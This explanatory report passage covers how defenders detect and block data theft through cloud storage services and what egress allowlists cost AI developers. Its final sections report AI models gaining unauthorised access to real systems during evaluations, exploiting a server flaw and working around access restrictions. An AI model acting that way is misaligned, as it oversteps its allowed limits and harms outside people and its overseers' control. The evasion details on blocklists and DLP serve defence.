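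Hajda and colleagues used Firefox data from April to September 2025, in which about one user in five made at least one real ECH connection on a given day. But Firefox made only about 180 million real ECH connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion that carried a dummy ECH message, so real ones were about 0.3% of the combined total. Browsers send the dummy so that a filter can't pick out real ECH connections by the presence of the message.

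These figures are more than a year old, and the share has probably grown. But in April 2026, Ristić still described Cloudflare as the only server-side supporter of ECH. OpenSSL, the encryption software on most web servers, had just added ECH in version 4.0, and he expected that release to take some years to spread.

ECH therefore probably has little effect so far on uploads to Google Drive or OneDrive, which run on Google's and Microsoft's own servers. It wouldn't help a thief much there anyway, because a company that uses those services already allows their domains. ECH is more useful for reaching a small, blocked file-sharing site that uses Cloudflare, so it could weaken blocklists in the cases where they now work best.

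For now, a company can still recognise most real ECH connections, because Cloudflare puts the same name in the readable part of every one. Hajda and colleagues cite research showing that Russia blocks connections with that name. They also found 5,207 sites where ECH worked for the main domain but consistently failed for subdomains such as "www", "cdn" or "api". A program that uploads through a site's API might therefore still reveal the site's name.

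The readable name can also mislead. Hajda and colleagues found eight ECH configurations that displayed Google's domain name but ran on Amazon's servers in Tokyo, and three more that ran on servers of the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki. A filter that logged only the readable name would have recorded connections to these servers as visits to Google. Comparing the name with the IP address's owner would have exposed the mismatch.

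Companies can also turn ECH off by disabling it in the browsers they manage, or by removing the encryption keys from DNS answers so that browsers send the real name unencrypted. Campling and colleagues warn that these measures don't cover personal devices, some non-browser programs, or machines an intruder controls. Two of the draft's five authors work for Broadcom, which sells web filtering products, so they have an interest in the problem. The warning about compromised machines is still reasonable, because an intruder can bring a program that ignores the browser's settings. Removing the keys from DNS answers would be harder to avoid, because it affects every program that uses the company's DNS server.

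### Blocking a service that nobody needs

A blocklist works well against a service the company never uses. If the engineering firm keeps its drawings in Dropbox and OneDrive, it can block MEGA without inconveniencing anyone. In the C0015 ransomware case, both uploads went to MEGA, so a block would have stopped at least the first attempt and left a log entry that could have warned the victim before the encryption. Since many ransomware crews choose services their victims don't use, such a block is probably worth having.

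Blocklists also remain useful against the large share of malware that connects to attackers' own servers. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues (2023) built a tool that runs malware with made-up internet replies to reveal what it would do even if its real server is gone. They ran it on 3,000 random Windows malware samples, 1,000 from each year from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 2,598 (87%) communicated only with servers that the attackers seemed to control.

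The share was even higher for uploads. About 800 of the 3,000 samples could upload files, and 95% of those used only attackers' servers. The researchers counted a server as the attackers' if it had a bad reputation or was missing from a list of the million most popular sites, so they may have miscounted some obscure legitimate services.

The number of samples that relied entirely on legitimate services rose from 53 in 2020 to 173 in 2022. A report by the security company Recorded Future, summarised in SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*, found that at least a quarter of more than 400 malware families had abused legitimate services over two years. The report counted families, while Yao and colleagues counted samples, which may explain why the report's share is higher.

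A thief can get around a block by switching services. This is easy with rclone and takes more work with custom malware, but a group may have done that work in advance. SecurityWeek reports that POLONIUM had malware that received commands through Dropbox from October 2021 and through MEGA from April 2022. The group's CreepyDrive, which used OneDrive, dates from February 2022. The engineering firm could have blocked MEGA, but POLONIUM would still have had tools for Dropbox and OneDrive, which the firm relies on.

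Yao and colleagues found four malware families that had moved between services or accounts. One kept a file on Dropbox and later put a file with the same name on Google Drive, and another moved a program from GitHub to Discord within about four months. The other two opened new accounts on the services they already used. Four families are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers don't say whether a block or a closed account prompted any of the moves. Still, these cases show that attackers can change services without changing much else in an operation.

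### How quickly do providers remove abuse?

An engineering firm that has to permit Dropbox may hope that Dropbox will close the thief's account. Yao and colleagues tested how well this kind of cooperation works. They added 7,000 samples that the security company Netskope suspected of abusing legitimate services, bringing the total to 10,000. They confirmed abuse in 893 of them, involving 29 services, which did not include OneDrive or MEGA.

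For 430 of the 893 samples, some of the content the malware used was still online, a total of 129 items such as files, posts and code repositories. On average, an item had existed for 253 days when someone first submitted the related malware to VirusTotal.

That average leaves out content that had already disappeared, so it may overstate the usual delay. It also depends heavily on 37 items at GitHub and Dropbox. For the other 92, the researchers' figures imply an average of about 95 days. The delay mainly measures how long the malware went unnoticed, since a provider may have had no reason to suspect the content before the malware was discovered.

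The researchers then reported all 129 items to the providers, which removed 65 of them. (The paper's figures for individual providers add up to 66.) The table shows the providers that received the most reports.

| Provider | Average age of items when malware was first submitted | Average response to report | Reported | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Drive) | 59 days | 138 days | 42 | 11 |
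| GitHub | 583 days | 103 days | 27 | 1 |
| Discord | 51 days | 2 days | 21 | 17 |
| Pastebin | 118 days | 1 day | 13 | 13 |
| Dropbox | 813 days | 11 days | 10 | 10 |
| Ten others | Varied widely | 1–14 days | 16 | 14 |

Google and GitHub received more than half of the reports and removed 12 of 69 items, while the other providers removed about nine in ten. Yao and colleagues complained that Google offered no way to attach evidence to a report, which might have slowed its response. But GitHub kept the researchers informed and still removed only one item. Google's blogging service removed all four items reported to it in an average of five days, so a company's response can vary widely between its products.

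Dropbox removed all ten items within 11 days on average, but they had been online for more than two years on average before anybody submitted the malware that used them. Earlier discovery could therefore have shortened their time online far more than a faster response from Dropbox, which would have saved a few days.

A report can also lead a provider to other abuse by the same person. Yao and colleagues started with one malicious post on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and found 46 more from the same user. One of those led to a second account with 30 posts. Pastebin removed all 76 additional posts. A storage provider might use one folder of stolen data to find a group's other accounts, though thieves could make this harder by registering each account separately.

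The study's findings are much more about malware delivery than theft. Google Drive appeared most often because 263 samples downloaded a program from it and ran it. Only four samples uploaded files to Dropbox. Another 106 uploaded files to VirusTotal, but those files are unlikely to be stolen documents. Others sent short messages to Discord or Slack, which malware often does to report details such as the victim's username. The researchers examined malware, so a thief who copied a file server with rclone would not appear in their figures.

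Google can stop malware from downloading a malicious program to the next victim's machine by deleting the program from Google Drive, but by the time Dropbox closes an account full of stolen drawings, the thief may already have another copy.

In extortion cases, even Pastebin's one-day response would usually be too slow, because the upload can finish within hours. A response within 11 days could help more against spies like Chimera, who kept returning to the same victim. Somebody would still need to report the account to the provider.

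### Microsoft's action against POLONIUM

Microsoft could act against POLONIUM without waiting for a victim to complain because it ran OneDrive, had a team that tracked espionage groups, and sold security software that could find the malware on customers' machines. It suspended more than 20 malicious OneDrive applications created by POLONIUM, disabled the group's accounts, warned the affected organisations and updated its antivirus software to quarantine the group's tools.

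POLONIUM was still hard to spot. OneDrive scans uploaded files for malware, but the group didn't keep its malware there. It also controlled the accounts and their security settings, so its sign-ins looked like those of an ordinary customer. Its applications did stand out, because they asked for only two permissions, worked only with OneDrive, and made an unusual number of searches. Microsoft recommended an alert for this pattern.

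By Microsoft's announcement on 2 June 2022, POLONIUM had targeted or broken into more than 20 Israeli organisations in three months. Microsoft doesn't say how much data the group had taken through OneDrive. CreepyDrive had no way to label its victims, so Microsoft thought the group probably used a separate account for each copy of the malware. If so, closing one account would have protected only one victim, and Microsoft had to find every account.

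POLONIUM kept operating after it lost the OneDrive accounts. ESET's *APT group POLONIUM targets Israel with Creepy malware* (2022) reports activity as late as September that year, and the group's malware that used Dropbox and MEGA predated Microsoft's announcement. The loss may still have cut off its access to some victims and forced it to rebuild part of its operation.

Dropbox and MEGA would probably find it harder to do what Microsoft did. Neither sells security software that runs on large numbers of office computers, so they are less likely to find the malware and trace it to an account. MEGA also can't read its customers' files. Both probably depend more on reports from victims and researchers, who may not find the malware until long after the first upload.

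## What can defenders do while the service stays open?

The engineering firm needs both Dropbox and OneDrive, so it can't block either. It can ask the providers to refuse accounts it hasn't approved, and it can watch its own computers and cloud tenants for signs of theft, without waiting for a provider to find the thief's account.

### Tenant restrictions at Microsoft

A tenant restriction tells Microsoft which company's network a sign-in comes from, so that Microsoft can apply that company's rules. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes how this works when a company uses its own web proxy:

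1. An administrator writes a policy in Microsoft's cloud that names the outside tenants staff may use and blocks all others.
2. Somebody on the company's network tries to sign in with an account from an outside tenant.
3. The proxy decrypts the sign-in request and adds a header, a line of extra information that travels with a web request. This header identifies the company and its policy.
4. Microsoft's sign-in service looks up the policy and refuses the sign-in if the policy doesn't allow that tenant.

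The proxy has to decrypt traffic to Microsoft's sign-in addresses, but not the uploads themselves. That is a much smaller job than decrypting everything.

This method can miss an upload that doesn't begin with a sign-in. If somebody signs in on a home computer and copies the access token to a work laptop, the proxy has no sign-in request to label. CreepyDrive did contact Microsoft's sign-in service from the victim's machine, so a header on that request might have stopped it.

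One of Microsoft's two remedies for copied tokens is Global Secure Access, a service that can route a laptop's traffic through Microsoft's own network filter. According to *Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026) by Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, the service blocks a token for Microsoft Graph if somebody obtained it outside the trusted network. Microsoft Graph is the API for Microsoft 365 data, and spies have used OilBooster to upload files to OneDrive through it. The protection works with any browser or operating system and doesn't require a company proxy.

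The other remedy is a Windows setting that Microsoft labels a preview. It protects SharePoint and Exchange as well as sign-ins, but it doesn't cover Chrome, Firefox or programs built on Microsoft's .NET software. A company that relies on it needs further Windows controls to stop uncovered programs from reaching Microsoft's services.

Some gaps remain whichever method the company chooses. The restriction doesn't work for consumer OneDrive accounts at their older web address, but the company can block that address at its proxy without losing its business storage. A header added by a proxy has no effect on material that requires no sign-in, such as a file shared through a public link, or on a laptop whose traffic doesn't pass through the proxy.

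A blocked attempt may not appear in the company's Microsoft logs. When a program signs in with its own identity instead of a person's, Microsoft logs the refusal only in the tenant that received the request, which in a theft would be the thief's. The company would have to rely on its proxy's log to learn of the attempt.

Microsoft rates the Global Secure Access version as medium effort to set up, with a high impact on users. At the engineering firm, for example, staff may have accounts in several clients' tenants, and the firm would have to add each client to the policy before work for that client could continue.

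### Google and Dropbox

Google's version also uses a header, which lists the domains whose accounts may use Google services. But Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* tells administrators to add it to all traffic for google.com addresses, so the company has to decrypt its employees' searches and email along with their sign-ins. On ChromeOS laptops, administrators can set the restriction on the device instead of using a proxy.

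The restriction applies to services that require a sign-in. Search and YouTube stay open, and Google warns that anonymous access to other services may continue too. The restriction can also interrupt legitimate work. For example, an employee who manages a mailbox for another organisation will see errors unless the list includes that organisation's domain. Still, this type of control addresses a case like Linwei Ding's, in which the employer had to permit the service but not the employee's personal account.

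Dropbox's *Network control* describes a similar header for Dropbox, available only on the Enterprise plan. Dropbox says the control covers its website and desktop program, but doesn't say whether it covers other programs that upload through the API, as Crutch and much of the other malware on MITRE's list do. A company should ask Dropbox about this before relying on the control.

### What does TLS inspection cost?

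A proxy must perform TLS inspection to add these headers. It creates its own certificate for the site the employee wants and presents it to the laptop. The laptop accepts the certificate because the company has installed the proxy's root certificate, which the laptop uses to verify the others.

*Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes the risks of a proxy that runs on the user's own machine. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to that machine. The proxy also holds readable copies of everything that passes through it, and some applications refuse its certificates because they accept only their own. The paper argues that the readable copies matter little on a personal machine, since an attacker who controls the proxy probably controls the machine already. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company gateway, which handles every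 employee's passwords and files. The US National Security Agency published an advisory about these risks, which CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) recommended to administrators.

Inspection can also break the service. Microsoft permits decryption of its sign-in traffic for tenant restrictions, but its *Understanding implications when using network intermediation* strongly advises against decrypting other Microsoft 365 traffic. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, uses long-lived connections that many proxies interrupt, and Outlook may fall back to a slower protocol. The addresses that proxy rules must cover can change every week. Microsoft warns administrators when at least 30% of requests from one location show signs of interference. Cisco, which sells gateways, lists slow email, poor SharePoint performance and trouble with Teams as typical symptoms.

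Microsoft argues that inspecting traffic to its own domains has almost no security benefit, because anything sent there is known to be good. This makes sense for malicious websites, but it is wrong about exfiltration, since POLONIUM's uploads also went to Microsoft's servers. Microsoft would also like customers to rely on the security features it sells with Microsoft 365, though its complaints about breakage seem fair.

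Gateway makers have largely accommodated Microsoft by letting customers exempt its traffic from decryption. Cisco's gateway has a setting that does this for Microsoft 365, and Zscaler's *About Microsoft One Click Options* describes an option that exempts a list of addresses chosen by Microsoft. A company that turned on such an option years ago may believe it is inspecting uploads to OneDrive when it isn't. If the exemption includes the sign-in addresses, the proxy can't add the tenant restriction header either.

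### Limiting which rented storage a machine can reach

Companies that rent both computers and storage from a cloud provider can control storage requests without TLS inspection. The provider decrypts every request anyway, so it can check who sent it and who owns the destination.

Suppose the engineering firm runs simulations on computers rented from Amazon and keeps the results in Amazon S3. An intruder on one of those computers wants to copy the results to an S3 bucket (a storage area) in their own Amazon account. The intruder could sign the copy request with credentials taken from the firm or with their own.

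*Building a Data Perimeter on AWS* (AWS, 2025), from Amazon's cloud business, describes one policy for uploads made with the firm's credentials and another for uploads made with the intruder's. A service control policy limits what the firm's own identities may do, and can stop the first kind of upload by confining them to buckets the firm owns. It has no effect on the intruder's credentials, which belong to another customer, so an endpoint policy covers those. The endpoint is a private connection between the firm's rented network and an Amazon service, and its policy applies to every request that uses the connection, no matter whose credentials signed it.

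The endpoint policy has to name the firm's own organisation. AWS warns against a rule that only requires the identity and the bucket to belong to the same organisation, because an outsider's account and bucket would satisfy it.

Coverage ends in several places:

- An endpoint handles requests only within its own Region, Amazon's term for a group of data centres in one area. A request to a bucket in another Region takes a different path and escapes the policy. AWS suggests blocking such requests at a proxy, which can read the Region in the server name without decrypting anything.
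- A laptop can collect data on the company network and later join public Wi-Fi. AWS suggests a permanent VPN connection, or virtual desktops that keep the work on computers inside the controlled network.
- Some services let a customer share a disk snapshot or database copy with another account. The firm still owns the copy, so a rule about ownership allows the request. The firm has to forbid the sharing action itself.
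- Amazon Athena, a service for querying data, can write its results to a bucket that anybody owns. A broad exception for requests that Amazon makes on the firm's behalf would therefore allow more than the firm probably intends.

The firm also needs exceptions for legitimate outside storage. The AWS Security Blog gives the example of SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, which loads pre-trained models from buckets that Amazon owns. Business partners' buckets may need exceptions too. The blog recommends checking the owner's account as well as the bucket's name, because if a partner deletes a bucket, a stranger can create a new one with the same name.

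Google's equivalent is a service perimeter, a boundary around a customer's projects and networks in Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud, a copy between two storage buckets succeeds if both are inside the perimeter and fails if one is outside. A rented computer inside the perimeter can't reach a bucket outside it. An intruder using a stolen credential from an unapproved network can't reach the data either, which would help when the intruder never touches the victim's machines.

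The perimeter covers only some of Google's own services. It doesn't block third-party services, so the firm would still need a firewall or proxy to prevent an upload to Dropbox or MEGA. Google also says the perimeter doesn't fully control metadata, such as bucket names. Administrators can first run a perimeter in a trial mode that records requests without refusing them, which is useful because few companies have a complete list of the transfers they depend on.

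An intruder with enough administrative power may be able to change any of these policies. Storm-0501 used such power to remove several protections from its victim's Azure storage. The perimeter is therefore much stronger against a stolen employee login than against a stolen administrator account, unless very few administrators can change the policies.

### Signs of a theft in progress

Detection starts from actions the thief has to take, such as running a program, reading files or sending them out. Employees do the same things for legitimate reasons, so the table lists each main signal with the innocent activity most likely to trigger it.

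| Signal | What the defender records | Innocent activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Known copying program | Program names and the commands that start them | Approved backups and file migrations |
| Upload volume | Data sent by each machine or account, compared with its past | A first full backup, large video files, automated software builds |
| New use of a storage API | Which program contacts which storage service | A newly installed or updated application |
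| DLP match | Contents of files | Drawings sent to a client |
| Decoy document | Any access to a file nobody needs | Backup and antivirus software, a curious employee |
| Provider's audit log | Sign-ins, downloads, sharing and changed settings | A new laptop downloading its owner's files |

### Programs and volume

Security companies publish rules for detecting rclone. Elastic's rule applies when a Windows program called rclone starts with an instruction to copy or synchronise files. The rule also checks the original name that Windows programs usually store inside the file, so it can match a copy that an intruder has renamed to look like a security product. A mismatch between the two names is itself suspicious, since an administrator has little reason to disguise a backup tool.

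Splunk's *Detect RClone Command-Line Usage* takes a similar approach. Splunk expects few false positives because the rule covers only rclone, but that is true only where nobody uses rclone for legitimate work. Elastic recommends exempting approved backup jobs.

Splunk's rule also needs software on each computer that records the full command, and defenders have to turn the rule on. By default it runs once an hour and searches a one-hour period that ended ten minutes earlier, so an alert could arrive up to about 70 minutes after rclone starts. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the C0015 intruders, whose uploads ran for three hours. But Akira has taken data just over two hours after getting in, so a 70-minute delay could use up most of the time a victim has to react.

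Rules written to detect one program miss others, so MITRE recommends looking for any program that opens many files in a sensitive folder, perhaps packs them into an archive, and then sends a large amount of data to a storage service. MITRE is especially interested in cases where the program has no obvious reason to do this, such as Excel uploading to Dropbox. This approach could catch custom malware as well as rclone, but it requires the firm to join records from the computer with records from the network and to know what each program normally does.

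Volume is the simplest signal to collect because the firm can measure it without decrypting anything. It works much better for detecting a ransomware crew copying a file server than an insider or a spy who takes data slowly. A sensibly set volume alarm would not have flagged Ding's uploads, for example.

Comparing each account's activity with its own past helps, but it causes false alarms when people's work changes. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examined the false alarms of a system that scores unusual behaviour in Amazon's cloud. Travelling employees caused about 38% of them, automated software builds 31%, and administrators working at night 21%. Letting staff register trips, scoring the build systems separately and recording planned maintenance reduced the false positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%, which is still high for a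 system that examines thousands of events.

### DLP and encrypted files

DLP software can search files for patterns such as card numbers, or compare them with known confidential documents. At the engineering firm, it might recognise a drawing even if the employee had changed the file name. A gateway needs TLS inspection to do this, but software on the laptop doesn't because it can read the file before the upload begins.

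Data loss prevention (DLP) can't recognise a file that has already been encrypted. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration in SaaS Clouds* (Wilson and Avery, 2016) lists this first among DLP's limitations, and it is at least as relevant now that rclone has built-in encryption. The paper also notes that DLP enforces rules written in advance, so it may miss a kind of theft that nobody anticipated.

Blocking every file that data loss prevention (DLP) software can't read would also stop password-protected payroll files and encrypted backups. If a company teaches staff to encrypt sensitive documents, it would block the files of those who comply. An alert may be more practical than a block, particularly if the computer's log shows that the program creating the encrypted file had just read hundreds of drawings. DLP probably works best against carelessness and insiders who don't expect it.

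### Decoy documents

A decoy document is a fake file that no employee needs, placed where a thief is likely to look. The engineering firm could put a drawing of a nonexistent product in each shared folder. If the file server reports that somebody has opened a decoy, the firm has an alarm that doesn't depend on the upload program, the destination or the size of the theft. A thief who copies a whole shared drive will also copy the decoys.

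Another type contains a hidden beacon, which contacts the defender when somebody opens the document outside the company. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that the beacon fails if the thief opens the file offline or through a service that removes active content. The beacon also alerts the defender later, when the thief already has the files, so it is more useful for discovering a theft than for stopping one.

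One experiment suggests that decoys can work very well against insiders. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes a study by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers approving loans. The students earned a commission on approved loans, and a larger one if they broke the rules by sending the customer to a private lender. The researchers mixed in fake loan requests, and when these made up 20% of the list, the decoys exposed all the misuse.

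That result doesn't apply directly to stolen drawings. The students chose individual records to misuse and couldn't tell which were fake. A company is also unlikely to make a fifth of its files fake, since employees would keep opening them by mistake. But a thief who copies everything has to touch only one decoy to set off an alert, so far fewer decoys might be enough.

Decoys have to be believable. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises earlier systems for producing generic fakes and tries to build decoys from information about the particular organisation. For the engineering firm, the decoys would use its own project numbers and naming style.

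Wilson and Avery proposed automatically generating a decoy from each file a customer uploads to cloud storage. Their program would replace the numbers in the document with false ones and store both versions, so that a thief couldn't tell which was real. This could protect a customer from a thief who takes one version, but not from one who takes both. They left building a working prototype across several providers to future research.

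### What the audit log adds

A provider's audit log can reveal only the events it records. When Wilson and Avery compared providers in 2016, Dropbox's folder log covered creating, deleting and restoring folders. Google Drive's activity log included uploads, edits and sharing, but not downloads. A thief could apparently have downloaded a folder from either service without the download appearing in these logs.

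Current logs can be much more detailed. For example, Google Cloud records requests that cross a service perimeter. An unexpected refusal may be an early warning that somebody is testing what they can reach, but it may equally mean that an employee has changed jobs and still has their old permissions.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good detection rule produces mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 large uploads a week, one of which is a theft, and a rule catches every theft but also flags 1% of innocent uploads. Each week the rule will raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms will be thefts.

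Requiring several signals to agree quickly raises the odds that a flagged upload is a theft. Suppose each rule catches 90% of thefts and flags 1% of innocent uploads. A theft is then 90 times as likely as an innocent upload to trigger the rule, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of theft by 90. Starting at 1 to 9,999, the odds rise to about 1 to 111 after one alarm, 1 to 1.2 after two, and 73 to 1 after three.

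| Rules that must all agree | False alarms per week | Chance of catching the theft | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

This also makes a company more likely to miss the theft. It could instead investigate whenever either of two rules is triggered. It would then catch 99% of thefts, but it would also get about 199 false alarms a week.

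Most companies also face far fewer than one theft a week. With one theft a year, requiring two rules to agree would produce about 52 false alarms a year, and an alarm would have only a 1.5% chance of being real. Requiring three would raise that chance to about 58%.

These figures depend on the rules being independent, and in practice they often aren't. A nightly backup might use rclone, send a large amount of data and contact a storage service. If half of the innocent uploads that trigger the first rule also trigger the second, the two rules together leave 50 false alarms a week instead of 1. A large upload and a sign-in from another country are more likely to have separate explanations, although an employee on a business trip could cause both. A company choosing a second rule should therefore consider which innocent activities would trigger both rules, as well as how accurate each rule is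 alone.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites figures from a real security operations centre, where analysts monitor alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. In another 49% of alerts, the rule had correctly identified the activity, but there was a legitimate business reason for it. An alert about an approved rclone backup would be in this group. Better software can't easily remove such alerts, because the rule worked as intended.

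### Measured detection rates

There doesn't seem to be an independent figure from 2025 or 2026 for how often companies detect data being stolen through cloud storage, and the closest academic work doesn't measure this. Vendors may publish detection rates for their own products, but they have an interest in the result and can choose the test.

*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested a two-stage detector on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The first stage separated I2P from ordinary traffic, finding 99.7% of the I2P connections and wrongly flagging 0.006% of the others. The second stage tried to separate file transfers from web browsing within I2P. It caught 92.85% of the transfers but wrongly flagged 12.57% of the browsing.

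The second stage is closer to the cloud storage problem, because almost nobody at an ordinary office needs I2P, while thousands of employees may use OneDrive. In the test, about two-thirds of the I2P traffic was exfiltration. At a company with 10,000 innocent uploads a week, a detector that wrongly flagged 12.57% of them would produce about 1,260 false alarms a week.

*Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports catching about 98.8% of attacks in a 2018 collection of network traffic, with a false positive rate of about 2%. At 50,000 connections an hour, that rate produces roughly 1,000 false alerts an hour, compared with 2,750 for an older method. No team of analysts could properly investigate an alert every 3.6 seconds, though the paper presents the reduction as the difference between an overwhelmed team and one that can function.

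Prevention is no better measured, since the documentation for tenant restrictions and cloud perimeters explains what they should block but gives no success rates. A company can at least test its own settings. Microsoft's instructions include trying to sign in to an unapproved tenant from a company computer and checking that the attempt fails. The engineering firm could do the same with Dropbox, and repeat both tests whenever somebody changes the proxy.

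## What would an allowlist cost an AI developer?

An allowlist would stop an upload to any storage provider the company hasn't approved, even if the upload triggers no alarm. The engineering firm might manage with a fairly short list, since its staff mostly need Dropbox, Microsoft 365 and the websites of suppliers and clients. A short list would be harder for an AI developer, because its researchers download other people's code, data and models all day, and some of the AI systems they test are supposed to browse the web.

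An AI developer may also have more to lose from a single upload. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are enough to run a copy of it, so a thief who gets them has the main product of the training run without paying for it.

### Which outside services does it need?

A company can keep an internal copy (a mirror) of an outside service so that most of its machines never contact the original. It can also allow access only to its own tenant or account on the service, or leave the service open. Developers don't normally publish their allowlists, so the table is a general inventory.

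| Need | Internal mirror? | Restrict to the company's own tenant? | What has to stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosts, such as GitHub | Yes, for public code | Yes, for the company's code | Contributions to outside projects |
| Package registries | Yes | No need | The mirror's own downloads |
| Model and dataset hubs, such as Hugging Face | Yes, for selected files | Sometimes | Publishing models and data |
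| Rented computing and storage | No | Yes | Connections to approved accounts |
| Email, chat, documents, payroll | Rarely | Usually | Messages and files for outsiders |
| Customers' connections | No | No | Incoming requests and the replies |
| Web access for AI agents | Partly, with saved pages | No | Live browsing |
| Collecting web pages for training | No | No | Downloads from almost any site |

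Package registries are the easiest to mirror. They are public libraries of ready-made software components, and one research program may depend on hundreds of these. With a mirror, a download takes four steps:

1. The researcher's machine asks the mirror for a component.
2. If the mirror has no copy, it fetches one from the public registry. Only the mirror needs permission to connect there.
3. The mirror checks the component, for instance against a list of known malicious ones.
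4. It passes the component to the researcher's machine, which never connects to the outside.

GitHub and Hugging Face accept both uploads and downloads, so a thief on a machine that can reach either site could upload stolen files there. A read-only mirror gives researchers the public code and models without the upload function. Staff who publish their work still need to upload it, but the company can require a separate machine and a second person's approval. Nobody is likely to copy a whole model hub, so the mirror's operators would add items on request.

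Rented computing can't be mirrored, but the company can use Amazon's and Google's endpoint policies and perimeters to confine its machines to its own accounts. Tenant restrictions impose a similar limit on much business software.

Any developer that sells access to its models has to accept connections from customers. The customer opens the connection and the developer's servers reply, so a rule against new outbound connections needn't block this traffic. The developer can also put a gateway between its customers and the machines that hold the model weights. Those machines then respond to the gateway and never need to contact the internet.

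AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, are the hardest AI systems to restrict with an allowlist. An agent doing research may need any page on the web, so nobody can list its destinations in advance. Saved pages are enough for some training and tests, but not for a question about this morning's news. However, a developer can run the agent's browser away from the machine that holds the weights, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that has web access but no secrets. This works less well for an agent that needs both the web and the company's confidential code.

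### OpenAI's deny-by-default policy

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes default-deny egress in the company's research environment, which runs on Microsoft's Azure. Machines there can send traffic only to "specific predefined Internet targets". OpenAI uses private connections to outside services that offer them, which keeps the allowlist short because those services don't need a route through the internet.

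OpenAI also keeps its storage for research weights behind private connections, and researchers need approval from several people for access. Permissions for sensitive resources expire unless somebody renews them. OpenAI doesn't say how long the allowlist is or how many exceptions it makes, though it calls exceptions "vital" in some cases.

The policy drew much more attention a year later, when the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) dates that report to 8 July 2025 and says it cited several unnamed people close to the company. According to McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, nothing could access external networks without explicit approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes the same rule as a way to protect model weights. The Financial Times may have meant the 2024 policy,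 or an extension of it to more of the company's systems.

The newspaper also reported on "information tenting", which limits which employees may know about a project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, and one person told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing." McKay reports that OpenAI has since refined the approach. The complaint was about sharing information inside the company, so it is weak evidence of how staff coped with the network rule.

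McKay connects the tighter security with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accused of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. An allowlist wouldn't prevent such training, because OpenAI has to send outputs to its customers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident.

OpenAI had used an allowlist since 2024 but still had to do much more disruptive work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after a security incident that summer involving Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.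 On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting to move to a stricter environment.

OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. Network isolation was only part of the cause, because OpenAI was also separating programs from each other and removing shared services. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That figure covers watching what the models do, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of an allowlist.

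### Anthropic's clusters and its suspension of web access

Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this change among the effort's results, so at least some clusters probably allowed outbound traffic by default before then. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training for safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

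These measures didn't cover tests that other organisations ran. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default. The test environment should connect only to the model's API, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its task.

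The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

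In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported the suspension two days later. The suspension will last until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

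Anthropic suspended internet access because of what its own models did, not to prevent theft. The suspension would also prevent an intruder from uploading files from a test machine, but it covers only evaluations, and Anthropic's products can still use the web.

The main drawback is probably that an allowlist limits what the developer's tests can measure. Сизов reports Anthropic's view that its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, isn't yet enough for skills such as search and computer use. Without the live web, the company has to test these skills on saved or simulated sites, where a model may behave differently.

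Google and Meta don't seem to have published comparable statements about outbound traffic from their research machines. They may well have similar rules but keep them private, as companies often do.

### Where do the costs fall?

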